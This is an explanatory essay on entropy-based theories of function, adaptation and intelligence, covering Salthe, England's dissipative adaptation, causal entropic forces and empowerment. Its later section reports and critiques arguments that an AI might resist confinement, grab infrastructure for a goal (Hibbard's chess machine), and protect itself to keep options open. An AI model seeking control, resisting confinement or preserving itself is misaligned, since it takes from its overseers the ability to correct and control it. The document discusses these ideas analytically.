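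Many philosophers of biology explain functions through natural selection. On this selected-effect account, the function of the heart is to pump because ancestral hearts that pumped well helped their owners to leave descendants, who inherited similar hearts. The thumping sound that hearts make is not their function, because it is not why they spread. The explanation uses only past events, so nothing in the future has to act on the present. The Nature Institute's *Natural Selection and the Purposes of Life* criticises this approach, but quotes the philosopher David Buller's description of it as about as great a consensus as philosophy has achieved.

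Making heat can itself be a selected function, as in shivering. But shivering spread because warmth kept animals alive, and an animal that could stay equally warm on less food would usually do better.

Salthe and Fuhrman used the heartbeat to try to explain natural selection by the second law of thermodynamics. A heart matters most to survival at moments such as an escape from a predator, when it beats fastest and the animal produces the most entropy. They argued that selection therefore acts on hearts mainly at their peak, and tends to favor the systems that produce entropy most effectively. They cited a 1977 study by Salthe and Martha Crump, in which the hind-leg proportions that mattered for jumping varied less than other proportions in frogs that jump, but not significantly less in frogs that do not.

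The frogs are evidence that selection acts strongly on traits that matter, but not that it favours entropy production. If two animals escape at the same speed, the one that uses less energy has more left for healing and reproduction. Salthe himself cites research, including work on insect wings, suggesting that evolution has made some organisms more efficient.

Herrmann-Pillath and Salthe offer a subtler reply in *Triadic Conceptual Structure of the Maximum Entropy Approach to Evolution* (2010). They accept that every step in evolution has ordinary causes, but argue that selection favours a general type of outcome, which different mechanisms can achieve. For instance, prey might become faster through longer legs or larger hearts. Speed explains the direction of change in both cases, so they call it a final cause that "supervenes" on the ordinary ones, meaning it depends on them but not on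 any particular set.

Herrmann-Pillath and Salthe extend this to autocatalytic cycles, in which one process speeds up a second, and so on until the last speeds up the first. A change that accelerates any step accelerates the whole cycle, and faster cycles draw resources away from slower ones. Energy flow therefore tends to grow, and they treat the universe's tendency to use up gradients as the more general final cause of this growth. Their account of speed reasonably describes what selection favours. But feedback and competition already explain why the cycles grow, much as they did for Lotka, and adding an aim of the universe explains nothing further.

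### The organism's own upkeep

Another approach locates purpose in how an organism maintains itself. The heart supplies the body with blood, and the body feeds and repairs the heart. Kant described an organism as a natural purpose because it is both cause and effect of itself. Gambarotto and Nahas (2022) explain in *Teleology and the Organism* that some of his successors treat this idea as a tool for finding mechanisms, while others think organisms really are purposive.

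On the second reading, organisms differ from artefacts. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) describes the traditional contrast between a tool, which gets its purpose from outside, and an organism, which appears to have a purpose of its own. Salthe's view makes organisms more like tools, with the universe as their user. But Salthe doesn't claim that the universe wants anything, whereas a carpenter using a hammer can want a nail driven in.

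Self-maintenance may be too common to show that something has a purpose. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, objects that lifeless autocatalysis meets the defining conditions of one leading organisational theory without having any purpose. Salthe could use this objection in his defence. He compared a tornado with a soldier in a firefight and left open whether the work they do differs objectively. Yet if self-maintenance were enough for purpose, the tornado's purpose would be to maintain itself, which is different from producing entropy.

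The two aims can also conflict. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, argue against Swenson that an organism must be able to slow its dissipation, because always using energy as fast as possible would soon kill it. They also require goal-directed behaviour to differ measurably, in principle, from behaviour without a goal. If every flow of energy already has the goal of maximising entropy production, having a goal makes no difference. Their own theory, which they call speculative, predicts that goal-directed behaviour speeds up entropy production. Even if experiments confirmed this, the extra entropy could be a sign that an organism is pursuing a goal rather than the goal itself.

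Salthe later abandoned part of his scheme. In *Habit-taking, final causation, and the big bang theory* (2016), he argues that true finality is a pull from the future, which rules out functions because they only maintain the present. He kept the second law as the real example of finality in nature. But heat leaves the heart because the surrounding blood and tissue are slightly cooler at that moment, and it would do so whatever the final state of the universe.

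## Jeremy England's dissipative adaptation, from 2013

Salthe explained the heat that organisms give off by the state the universe is heading towards. The physicist Jeremy England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started instead from the fact that a process which releases heat is more likely than the same process in reverse, and asked what this implies for anything that copies itself. He later extended the question to all matter driven by an outside source of energy. He proposed that such matter tends to reach arrangements whose formation involved absorbing and dissipating a lot of work, and called this dissipative adaptation. Effective accelerationists have since cited it in support of their movement.

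In 2013 England derived a minimum for the entropy that a self-copying system must produce. Between 2014 and 2016 he and two colleagues derived an equation for comparing how likely a driven system is to reach each of two outcomes. Readers often merge these separate results, neither of which implies that anything maximises entropy production.

### Crooks's relation

Both results rest on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999, a version of the fluctuation theorem that Dewar also used. Imagine filming every molecule of a system whose surroundings stay at a fixed temperature T, and then running the film backwards. The laws of motion permit both versions, but they are not equally likely. If the system releases heat Q in the forward version, then

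probability of the forward film / probability of the reversed film = exp(Q/kT).

Here kT is a typical energy of molecular jostling, about 4 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature, and Q/T is the entropy that the surroundings gain. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the entropy produced. Splitting one molecule of ATP, a cell's main fuel, dissipates about 20 kT, so the split is roughly 500 million times as likely as its exact reversal.

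The relation also holds when an external drive, such as shaking or flickering light, does work on the system, as long as the drive also runs backwards in the reversed film.

Crooks's relation sets only the ratio between the probabilities of a process and its reverse. A process can therefore release a lot of heat and still be very rare, as long as its reverse is rarer.

### The minimum cost of a copy

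England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied the relation to events that a biologist could recognise, such as one bacterium becoming two. A single event of this kind can happen through an enormous number of different molecular films. Averaging over all of them gives

P(reverse)/P(forward) = ⟨exp(−ΔS/k)⟩,

where ΔS is the total entropy produced, inside the system and outside it, and the angle brackets mean an average. The average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average, so

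average ΔS/k ≥ ln[P(forward)/P(reverse)].

Now suppose that each replicator makes copies at a rate g, and that a new copy falls back into its raw materials at a rate δ. In a short time dt, the chance of a copy is g dt and the chance of the reversal is δ dt. The dt cancels, which leaves

entropy produced per copy ≥ k ln(g/δ).

England applied this to an RNA molecule that copies itself in about an hour. RNA in water has a half-life of around four years, or 35,000 hours, and the natural logarithm of 35,000 is about 10.5, so each copy must produce at least 10.5 k of entropy. At 300 K that corresponds to 6.2 kilocalories of heat per mole (England's figure is 7), and the reaction releases about 10. DNA lasts far longer, so the same calculation gives it a higher minimum. The last column of the table reverses the calculation to find how fast each molecule could copy itself if every copy released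 10 kilocalories per mole.

| Molecule | Half-life in water | Minimum entropy per copy, at one copy an hour | Minimum heat (kcal/mol) | Fastest copying for 10 kcal/mol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA | 4 years | 10.5 k | 6.2 | One copy every 7 seconds |
| DNA | 30 million years | 26.3 k | 15.7 | One copy every 19 months |

On these figures, DNA could not copy itself once an hour by the same reaction, because the reaction does not release enough heat. England connected this with older arguments that RNA came before DNA in the origin of life. A fragile molecule has an advantage because it can grow faster on the same energy.

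The bound sets the minimum heat a replicator must release, and nothing in it pushes a replicator to release more. The RNA molecule copies itself about 550 times more slowly than its heat output would permit. A mutant that released twice the heat but copied itself no faster would satisfy the bound by a wider margin and gain nothing. England points out that extra heat raises the maximum growth rate, but a replicator can also raise that maximum by becoming less durable, which takes no extra heat.

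He made a similar estimate for the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which can divide every 20 minutes. He based the chance that a new cell falls apart into its food on the chance that all of its 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together, break spontaneously. This gave a minimum of about 42 kT of heat per bond. The bacterium releases about 220 kT per bond, less than six times the minimum, which England found remarkably efficient. In a preprint of the same paper, England (2012) had used a simpler model of how the cell disintegrates and put the minimum at about 75 kT per bond. He also warned in 2013 that slow steps in the cell's chemistry probably limit its growth much more tightly than thermodynamics does.

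### Whether the bound limits real replicators

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but argues that it does not connect an organism's heat output to its birth and death rates. This is because δ in the derivation is the rate at which a copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from, and real replicators almost always break down into something else.

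The RNA molecule illustrates the gap. Copying it releases a small molecule called pyrophosphate, so the true reversal has to take pyrophosphate back in. The four-year half-life is for a different reaction, in which water cuts the chain. England assumed that the true reversal is slower. Kolchinsky replies that nothing guarantees this, because the speed of the reversal depends on how much pyrophosphate is around. Experimenters have seen it take about a minute per unit of the chain when pyrophosphate was plentiful, and under those conditions 10.5 k is not a valid minimum.

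Kolchinsky also shows that a replicator cannot have both a constant copying rate and a constant rate of true reversal per copy. A catalyst speeds up a reaction in both directions. If existing copies help make new ones, they must also help turn copies back into ingredients, so reversals increase with the square of the population. If copies turned back mostly without help, new ones would also form mostly without help, and the molecule would not be replicating.

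If δ is simply the death rate, the minimum entropy production for *E. coli* is 7.6 k per division, since the cells die at a rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation. This is less than a cell produces by splitting one molecule of ATP. England estimates that a division actually produces 3.3 × 10^11 k, more than 40 billion times the minimum. The inequality is true in this case, but it places no practical limit on the bacterium.

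*Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports a milder doubt, which is that England's extended second law may be unnecessary because the traditional way of accounting for entropy already covers open systems.

### An equation for comparing outcomes

The minimum dissipation required for copying cannot explain why matter would organise itself in the first place. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (Perunov, Marsland and England, 2016) addresses this question by considering a system that starts in one state and could end in either of two others, A or B.

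Crooks's relation links the chance of reaching each outcome to the chance of going back. The heat released on the way equals the work W that the drive does minus any rise in the system's own energy E. Writing the relation once for A and once for B, and dividing one by the other, gives

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = (E_B − E_A)/kT + ln(R_A/R_B) + (D_A − D_B),

where R is the probability of returning to the start in the same amount of time, with the drive reversed, and

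D = −ln⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩.

This version compares two exact arrangements of particles. For outcomes that cover many arrangements, Perunov and colleagues replace energy with free energy and add a correction for how far each outcome is from internal equilibrium.

The energy term favours arrangements with low energy. If nothing drives the system and it has unlimited time, only this term matters, and the equation becomes the standard rule for matter at equilibrium.

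The reversal term favours outcomes from which the system could easily return. A low barrier between two states makes it easier to move in both directions, so states that are easy to return from are usually easy to reach.

The work term favours outcomes that the system reaches by absorbing work from the drive. If the drive does the same work every time, D is W/kT. Energy from the drive can lift a system over a barrier that jostling alone would rarely clear. If that energy then escapes as heat, the system can't use it to cross back.

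Perunov and colleagues illustrate this with a particle in the middle of three wells, with equal barriers to its left and right. The drive raises and lowers the left well and its barrier together, so the barrier to returning from the left well stays the same height. Suppose the barriers are normally 10 kT high and the left one rises and falls by 5 kT. When it is lowest, a hop to the left is about 148 times as likely as a hop to the right, and over a whole cycle it is about 27 times as likely. A typical hop to the left also releases 5 kT of heat, while a hop to the right releases none. The work term predicts a factor of e^5, which is the factor of 148 found when the barrier is lowest.

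The match is exact because the model is designed to make the other terms equal. Both outer wells have the same reversal probability, and the particle takes only one route to each.

### When dissipation does not decide the outcome

In other cases the reversal term can outweigh the work term. Suppose the drive always does 20 kT more work on the way to A than on the way to B. That alone would make A about 500 million times as likely as B. But if the chance of going back is 10^−12 from A and 10^−2 from B, the reversal term favours B by a factor of ten billion. Together, the two terms make B about 20 times as likely as A, although reaching B dissipates less.

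Rare paths can matter just as much, because the exponential in D gives the most weight to the paths that absorb the least work. Suppose that 99 out of 100 paths to A absorb 10 kT and the other absorbs nothing. The average is 9.9 kT, but D is only 4.6. If every path to B absorbs 5 kT, B has the higher D. Other things equal, B is about 1.5 times as likely as A, even though its paths absorb roughly half as much work on average, because the equation favours work that the system absorbs reliably.

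Perunov and colleagues exclude freak events by averaging only over typical paths. Someone who planted the same seed a million times would never see a full-grown plant assemble itself in the last ten seconds, so the calculation can ignore that path. This makes the work term measurable in principle. But the reversal term becomes the probability that the plant shrinks back into a seed along the route by which it grew, which no experiment could measure.

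Heat that a system releases while cycling through the same states does not help either. Once the system reaches a steady state, the average dissipated work and the correction for its fluctuations cancel exactly in the equation, however large both are. Dissipative adaptation therefore differs from Paltridge's principle, which concerns the entropy production of the steady state itself.

In the paper's second example, two types of replicator compete, and type B copies itself twice as fast as type A. Among outcomes with the same reversal probability, those in which B has taken over are the most likely and produced the most entropy. In this model, unlike in the 2013 paper, copies disappear when two of them meet, which avoids the inconsistency that Kolchinsky later identified.

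However, B produces more entropy per copy only because the model gives both types the same reversal rate. Entropy per copy depends on ln(g/δ), so if B's reversal rate were four times A's, B would produce less entropy per copy than A. B would still take over, since reversals are far too rare to affect either population. In both cases, B takes over because it copies faster. Perunov and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome was already obvious, and present the example to demonstrate a language that might be useful where outcomes are harder to guess.

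### Adaptation as a record of the past

On this account, matter driven by an outside force can look adapted to it because different arrangements absorb different amounts of work from the same force. A clump of particles absorbs more energy from an oscillating force if some of its natural vibrations match the force's frequency, just as a child on a swing goes higher if the pushes match the swing's rhythm. If the clump changes shape irreversibly while it is absorbing strongly, the change tends to last. After many such changes, its shape may reflect the force that formed it, without reproduction or natural selection.

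In a preprint of the paper, Perunov, Marsland and England (2014) made the strong claim that a driven system "progresses to states that are better adapted to the drive over time". In the published version, they called the idea that driven systems simply move towards more dissipation "too simple to be true in general". They instead inferred a system's history from its final state. If a drive reliably pushes a system into a state that is hard to leave, and that the system would hardly ever have reached otherwise, then the system must have absorbed and dissipated an exceptional amount of work on the way.

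A system that absorbed energy exceptionally well in the past may not do so now. Perunov and colleagues give the example of a wine glass that vibrates in tune with a singer's note until it shatters. The glass broke because it absorbed energy so well, but the shards hardly resonate. England had made the same point in 2015, when he accepted that the most likely outcome is sometimes a heap of broken pieces and that dissipation need not increase over time. He added that close to equilibrium a system produces extra entropy only while it is settling down, and ends in Prigogine's state of *minimum* entropy production. His central assumption, which he called speculative, was that a complex system has a vast and varied set of outcomes that are all equally easy to reverse.

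Perunov and colleagues expect dissipation to keep growing mainly in self-copying systems, because each copy can make more copies. As in Lotka's argument, this growth lasts only while food remains.

### Simulations and experiments

England's group first looked for the effect in simulations. In *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, Tal Kachman, Jeremy Owen and England simulated randomly jostling particles that could form and break bonds while a periodic force drove them. The particles came to form structures that resonated at the force's frequency, and the extra work these structures absorbed was key to stabilising them. This is the clearest support for the proposal, although it comes from a toy model of chemistry in which the force had a single frequency for structures to match.

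Jordan Horowitz and England reported a more mixed result in 2017. They simulated randomly wired networks of chemical reactions in which only rare combinations of concentrations allowed strong driving. The networks tended towards extreme states, but the driving was unusually weak in some of these and unusually strong in others. Matter can become stable by absorbing a lot of energy or by settling into a state that the drive hardly disturbs.

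England's laboratory evidence came mostly from experiments that other groups had run for other reasons. Syoji Ito and colleagues let silver nanoparticles assemble under a 1,064-nanometre laser. The particles formed clumps 50 to 100 nanometres across, and the wavelengths the clumps responded to most strongly shifted towards the laser's wavelength. England called this tentative support, and it is no more than that, because laser light also exerts direct forces on such particles, which could explain the clumps without a general principle.

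Another group shook a solution of small ring-shaped molecules that stack into fibres. Shaking snapped the longer fibres and exposed fresh ends, where new rings could attach. Fibres made of six-part rings could then compete with fibres of seven-part rings, which normally grow faster but may snap less easily. The work absorbed from shaking does help to explain which fibre succeeds here, because it creates more growing ends. The same energy delivered as gentle warmth would not.

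England's third example is metal beads in oil under a high voltage, which form branching chains that conduct well and dissipate more power. This example has the same weakness as Swenson's law, because the spheres in Lyon's account lowered their resistance even when that reduced dissipation.

By 2021 England and other colleagues, led by Pavel Chvykov, were using a different quantity to predict how driven matter behaves. They put three small robots with flapping arms inside a ring, where the robots could move only by knocking into one another. When the arms flapped in a regular pattern, the robots fell into orderly, repeating movements. The researchers explained this by "rattling", a measure of how randomly the drive makes a system move in each configuration. A system leaves high-rattling configurations quickly, so it spends more time in those with low rattling. Rattling differs from dissipation,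 since a group of robots can use a lot of battery power while moving in an orderly way. The theory is easier to test than the 2016 equation because researchers can estimate rattling by watching a system for a short time, whereas the equation depends on reversals that nobody can observe, such as a plant turning back into a seed.

In *A Formal Physical Framework for the Origin of Life*, Segal (2026) develops the earlier idea by deriving a statistical bias towards histories with more total dissipation and adding conditions that replicators must meet to persist, including accurate copying and enough resources. Segal proposes an experiment to detect the start of evolution in synthetic chemicals but does not report running it.

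### Do living things work better when they dissipate more?

In *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, Baiesi and Maes (2017) studied models of three biological processes and found that raising dissipation often failed to improve performance. This counts against the idea that dissipation explains how well living things function.

Their first model was of kinesin, a protein that carries cargo along filaments inside cells and runs on ATP. They raised the ATP concentration from 1 to 10 millimolar, roughly the range found in cells, while the protein pulled against a heavy load. Dissipation rose throughout, but efficiency peaked at about 3.5 millimolar and then declined.

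They represented organisms' daily clocks with a standard model of an oscillating chemical reaction and varied the speed of one pair of opposing steps. The oscillations were most regular at an intermediate speed of 0.84, in the model's units. Slowing the steps to 0.68 increased entropy production but made the timing less regular. In a model of how a sense organ returns to its normal activity after a stimulus, the error was smallest at an intermediate level of dissipation.

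These results have a common explanation. Suppose a particle steps to the right at a rate ψe^(E/2) and to the left at a rate ψe^(−E/2), where E is the strength of the push. The entropy produced by each step to the right depends only on the ratio of the two rates, which is e^E because ψ cancels out. But ψ sets how often the particle moves, and it can change with the push. A stronger push can lower ψ enough to slow the particle down, much as a crowd that shoves too hard at a narrow door gets through more slowly. In one of Baiesi and Maes's examples, ψ is proportional to e^(−E/2)/E. Raising E from 1 to 10 then increases the entropy production rate by 58% and reduces the particle's average speed by 84%.

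This is consistent with the 2016 equation, because the reversal term can account for such effects. But it undermines the popular reading of England's work, in which more dissipation means better adaptation. Kinesin that evolved to dissipate as much as possible would waste more of the cell's fuel.

### How much the equation can predict

The derivation of the 2016 equation appears to be sound, but it is difficult to predict anything new with it. Perunov and colleagues concede that finding the reversal probabilities would require knowing the rate of every possible transition in the system, and with those rates one could simulate the system directly.

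For living things, even a good estimate would be useless because these probabilities are so sensitive, as England's calculation for *E. coli* shows. His estimate of the minimum heat fell by a little under half between the preprint and the published paper, which is tolerable for a rough bound, but the corresponding estimate of the chance of reversal changed by a factor of e to the power of about 53 billion. An error of that size could hide any advantage that one outcome gains from its history of dissipation.

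A month after being planted in a pot of soil, a seed might be a healthy seedling or might have rotted. The sunlight becomes heat either way, so the difference in dissipation is small. The reversal term is astronomically small for both outcomes, and nobody can calculate for which outcome it is smaller. But a gardener can predict the result quite well from the age of the seed, the temperature and the amount of water.

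The same problem arises for planets. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but much closer to the Sun, so it receives about as much sunlight in total, and it turns that sunlight into heat without any life. To explain why the Earth has life and Mercury doesn't, a scientist would have to study each planet's water, atmosphere and chemistry, just as they would without the equation. Someone could draw the boundary more tightly, around a single pool or vent where a growing replicator would capture energy that otherwise passes through. Dissipation might well favour the replicator there, but chemistry would still determine whether one could form.

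The equation also assumes that the system exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature while something outside does work on it. A shaken flask meets these conditions, and a sunlit planet arguably meets them approximately. The universe as a whole does not, because as far as anyone knows there is nothing outside it to do work on it.

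## Intelligence as keeping futures open: causal entropic forces, from 2013

England's equation concerns the work that matter absorbed in the past, but other researchers have tried to explain intelligence by the futures still open to a system. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) proposed that adaptive behaviour might emerge when a physical agent moves to keep the widest range of future paths within reach. A tennis player does something similar when she returns to the middle of the court between shots, because from there she can reach most places the ball might land next.

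Alexander Wissner-Gross was a physicist at Harvard and MIT, and Cameron Freer a mathematician at the University of Hawaii. In their paper, they called the proposal a first step towards a formal link between intelligence and entropy, but Wissner-Gross described it as "a grand unified theory of intelligence" in Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013).

### Causal path entropy

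Boltzmann's formula counts the arrangements a system could be in now. Causal path entropy instead measures the variety of paths the system could follow from now until a chosen time τ, called the horizon. A path specifies the positions and momenta of all the parts at every moment in between. If P is the probability of a path, given the present state X, then

S_c(X, τ) = −k Σ P(path | X) ln P(path | X),

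where the sum covers every possible path. If there are N paths and all are equally likely, this is simply k ln N.

Wissner-Gross and Freer then push the system in the direction in which S_c rises fastest:

F = T_c × (slope of S_c at the present state).

"Causal Entropic Forces" calls T_c the causal path temperature, but T_c only sets the strength of the force. In one of the paper's simulations, a cart could swing a hanging pole upright only if kT_c was larger than the energy needed to lift the pole. For a real one-metre pole weighing 100 grams, that energy is about 1 joule, so T_c would have to be above 7 × 10^22 kelvin.

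The force disappears if all positions are equivalent, if the horizon is zero, or if the system and its surroundings are deterministic and so have only one possible future. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702*, complained that a simpler model he had published a decade earlier already contained the main relations.

### A room, a corridor and a dead end

A small floor plan shows how the calculation works. A square room measures three cells by three, and a dead-end corridor three cells long opens from the middle of one wall. At every step, a walker must move to a neighbouring cell, but not diagonally.

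From the dead end, the walker can only step into the middle of the corridor. It can then go on towards the room or turn back, so there are two paths of two steps. For any cell, the number of paths of a given length is the sum of its neighbours' counts for paths one step shorter.

| Starting cell | Paths of 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | S_c for 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the room | 4 | 13 | 34 | 110 | 4.70 k |
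| Room cell next to the corridor | 4 | 10 | 33 | 83 | 4.42 k |
| Far corner of the room | 2 | 6 | 16 | 51 | 3.93 k |
| Corridor, nearest the room | 2 | 6 | 13 | 41 | 3.71 k |
| Middle of the corridor | 2 | 3 | 8 | 16 | 2.77 k |
| Dead end | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2.08 k |

The last column gives the entropy if all paths from a cell are equally likely. This entropy rises by 1.63 k over the two cells between the dead end and the room end of the corridor, so the force in the middle of the corridor is about 0.82 kT_c per cell, towards the room. Inside the room, the force points to the centre.

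The force also depends on the horizon. In the middle of a corridor 20 cells long, a walker with a horizon of three steps has eight possible paths from its own cell and eight from each neighbouring cell, so the force on it is zero.

*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014), which applies the idea to groups of animals, also treats all available paths as equally likely. It says this assumption reflects an observer's ignorance of what an animal will do. On that reading, the principle belongs with Jaynes's rule for reasoning from incomplete information and gives no reason to expect a physical force.

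### Why this is not heat or entropy production

Moving from the dead end to the centre of the room increases the walker's causal path entropy by 2.6 k, but it need not release any particular amount of heat. Walking back into the dead end uses just as much energy per step.

The force can lower ordinary entropy. Real gases spread out to fill their container, but suppose the force acted on every molecule of a gas and gathered them all into the middle half. Each molecule would have half as much space, so the gas would lose k ln 2 of entropy per molecule, or 5.8 joules per kelvin for a mole. At 300 K, at least 1,700 joules of heat per mole would have to leave the gas to satisfy the second law.

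Wissner-Gross and Freer present their force as extending a supposed bias towards maximum entropy production from the present moment to a stretch of future time. But the variety of paths a system could take is a different quantity from the entropy produced along any one of them. Even a proof of Paltridge's principle or Swenson's law would therefore not establish that causal entropic forces exist.

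### The four simulations

Wissner-Gross and Freer tested the force in four computer simulations, applying it to chosen objects and letting ordinary mechanics govern the rest. As the science writer Philip Ball (2013) noted, the force acted on the objects only because the researchers had imposed it.

In the simplest simulation, a particle in a box moved to the centre, where it was furthest from the walls. This effect depended entirely on the walls, since without them every position would be equivalent.

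The next example had a cart with a pole hanging from it. The force acted only on the cart, yet the cart swung the pole up and balanced it upright. An upright pole can fall to any angle with little effort, whereas a hanging pole needs a hard push to swing up. The pole could also have reached every angle by spinning continuously, but its momentum would then have been mostly in one direction, which reduces the variety of paths. For this to work, the researchers had to choose a strong enough force and a horizon longer than the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

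The third simulation imitated tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows. A large disc stood for the animal and a small disc for the tool. A second small disc, which stood for the object the animal wanted, sat inside a tube too narrow for the large disc. The large disc knocked the tool into the tube, which freed the disc inside. The calculation counted the possible movements of all three discs, so freeing the trapped one added many new paths, even though the simulation gave that disc no value as food.

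In the last example, two discs sat in separate compartments, and a separate force acted on each. They could reach a third disc only by pulling on both ends of a string, and they lined up and pulled together. The researchers had chosen the masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling separately, and had started the discs at uneven positions so that they had to coordinate their timing.

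The movements are impressive because nobody programmed them. But the researchers chose the objects, the obstacles, the time horizon and the strength of the force, and those choices determined which movements would open up more paths.

### Kappen's objection

The simulations may have a more basic problem. According to *Comment: Causal entropic forces* (Kappen, 2018), their path entropy should be the same everywhere, so the force should be zero.

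Suppose time advances in small steps. At each one, known forces move the system by a definite amount and a random push moves it a little further. If the random push follows a bell curve with variance ν, the entropy of one step along a line is

s = (k/2) ln(2πeν).

The known forces shift the middle of the curve but do not widen it, so they do not appear in the formula. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps, so if ν is the same everywhere, the entropy of n steps is n × s wherever the system starts. Similarly, ten rolls of a die in a board game can produce any of about 60 million sequences, whichever square the counter is on.

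Wissner-Gross and Freer's own derivation supports Kappen here, because the variance it assigns to the random part of each step depends on temperature, mass and the length of the step, but not on position.

Kappen reports that the walls in the simulations were elastic, so they would not restore the force. A particle that bounces off an elastic wall follows a mirror image of the path it would otherwise have taken, so no path is lost. Position would matter if the walls were absorbing, because they would end any path that touched them. Position also mattered in the corridor, where the walker had fewer moves to choose from in the dead end, so its randomness varied from place to place.

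The answer would change if a path recorded only positions. A particle against a wall could then reach the same place by moving directly or by bouncing, which would lower the entropy of its next step by k ln 2. But Wissner-Gross and Freer also define paths by momentum, which distinguishes the two routes because a bounce changes the particle's direction.

Attaching a pole to the cart does not help either, because only the cart receives random pushes, and these fully determine how the pole moves. Kappen accepts that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation puzzles, since his calculation no longer holds if part of the system is unobserved. He does not think they can explain the box or the pole, and the 2013 paper never mentions that any variables must be hidden.

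Another repair is to let the noise vary with position, but the agent would then head for wherever the noise was greatest. A robot following this rule might prefer an icy pavement to a dry one because it could slip in more directions. Treating time as continuous makes the path entropy infinite. Kappen suggests comparing the paths with those the system would follow under some reference set of forces. That comparison does depend on position, but the 2013 paper does not specify the reference.

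If Kappen is right, the software must have computed something other than the published formula. This could happen if the program sampled a limited number of paths and grouped similar ones, because paths squeezed against a wall would fall into fewer groups. The idea of seeking varied futures may still hold in that form, but the result would depend on how someone chooses to group the paths.

### Grapes, marriage and make-believe physics

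In their *New Yorker* article *A Grand Unified Theory of Everything* (2013), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis called the proposal's physics "make-believe", because real carts do not balance poles unaided and real gas molecules do not gather in the middle of a box.

Marcus and Davis also doubted the theory as an account of behaviour. An ape offered a grape or a piece of cucumber takes the grape rather than waiting forever to keep both options open. People deliberately give up options when they marry, and this does not make them unintelligent. A defender could reply that marriage opens up other possibilities, such as raising children together. Marcus and Davis answer that the theory then needs a new definition of an option for each case.

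The corridor shows why this objection is serious. A walker that counts only steps will never fetch a sandwich from the dead end. If the modeller adds the rule that a hungry walker soon stops moving, fetching the sandwich may become the best choice. The new prediction comes from a fact about hunger that the modeller had to know was relevant.

At first, Ball thought the criticism was harsh. In *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), he defended the paper as a legitimate "what if" exercise, saying that physicists often invent a rule to see what it would produce. But he found the promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, exaggerated. The video claimed that the software could make money trading stocks, and Ball could not tell whether it had done so in a real market or a simple simulation.

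Ball's distinction between the paper and the publicity is fair, but the paper is less modest than he said. It suggests a "potentially universal" model of adaptive behaviour on the evidence of four small simulations. Wissner-Gross's website lists a 2015 essay, *Engines of freedom*, but no later technical paper with causal entropic forces in its title.

### Does seeking control come before intelligence?

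In io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross suggested that intelligence may emerge from the effort to control as many possible futures as possible. He argued that this reverses the usual story, in which engineers build a superintelligent machine and it then decides to take over the world. If he is right, an AI might resist confinement by nature. He mentioned an early simulation in which an agent on a pogo stick found a way to "break" the simulated world by bouncing in a particular way.

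One difficulty with this order of events is that an agent must know which futures each move would open before it can follow a causal entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents would estimate this by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world, but learning such a model and searching it quickly already takes a good deal of intelligence. Evolution could still have favoured intelligence and control together, with slightly better foresight bringing slightly more control, but then neither simply came first.

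His example of the board game Go has a similar gap. He said that the best programs choose the move that preserves the greatest fraction of possible *wins*, which assumes the goal of winning. A program designed only to preserve possible continuations would avoid finishing the game.

A more widely held argument supports a similar warning without any new physics. Keeping options open helps with almost any goal, so an agent may try to do so whatever it ultimately wants. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a machine told to play chess as well as possible, which might dismantle people's infrastructure to build itself more circuits. Others had called such tendencies "basic AI drives", but Hibbard prefers "unintended instrumental actions" because the machine takes them only as a means to its goal.

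Suppose a walker on the floor plan will have two steps to reach a randomly chosen cell, and must choose where to wait before it learns which cell. It should wait in the centre of the room, where it can reach 10 of the 12 cells, compared with only three from the dead end. If it then learns that the target is the corridor cell nearest the room, it should leave the centre and go there.

An agent that valued open options for their own sake would stay in the centre, like a tennis player who never runs for the ball. The two theories therefore predict the same behaviour while an agent is preparing, but different behaviour once it has a chance to achieve a goal. They also suggest different precautions, because a suitable goal could in principle remove the reason to seek control if control is only a means, but not if seeking control is what intelligence consists of.

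### Empowerment and maximum occupancy

A related measure called empowerment avoids the attraction to noise. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, eight years before the paper on causal entropic forces. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens next. As Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, sets it out, the quantity to maximise is

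I(S; A) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the information entropy of the resulting states and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once the action is known.

Suppose a panel has four buttons, each of which turns on a different lamp. If someone presses a button at random, the result has 2 bits of entropy. Knowing which button was pressed removes all of it, so the person has 2 bits of empowerment. If faulty wiring makes every button turn on a random lamp, the result still has 2 bits of entropy, but knowing the button tells us nothing about it, so the empowerment is zero.

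Empowerment also counts different routes to the same place only once. The walker in the centre of the room has 13 two-step paths, but they end in only six cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Empowerment at the dead end is 1 bit.

According to the more recent maximum occupancy principle, from the neuroscientist Rubén Moreno-Bote and colleagues, agents act to maximise the entropy of their future actions and states over an unlimited time. The principle concerns the paths an agent actually takes, so an agent that follows it wanders all over its box, whereas a particle driven by a causal entropic force settles in the middle because many paths lead out from there.

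Such an agent also tends to protect itself, even without survival as a goal, because a dead agent has no further actions. Suppose it values each step at 0.9 times the one before. If it always has two equally likely actions, each step is worth ln 2, or 0.69, before discounting, and the total is 0.69/(1 − 0.9) = 6.9. The agent prefers this to a single choice among ten equally likely actions followed by death, which is worth only ln 10, or 2.3.

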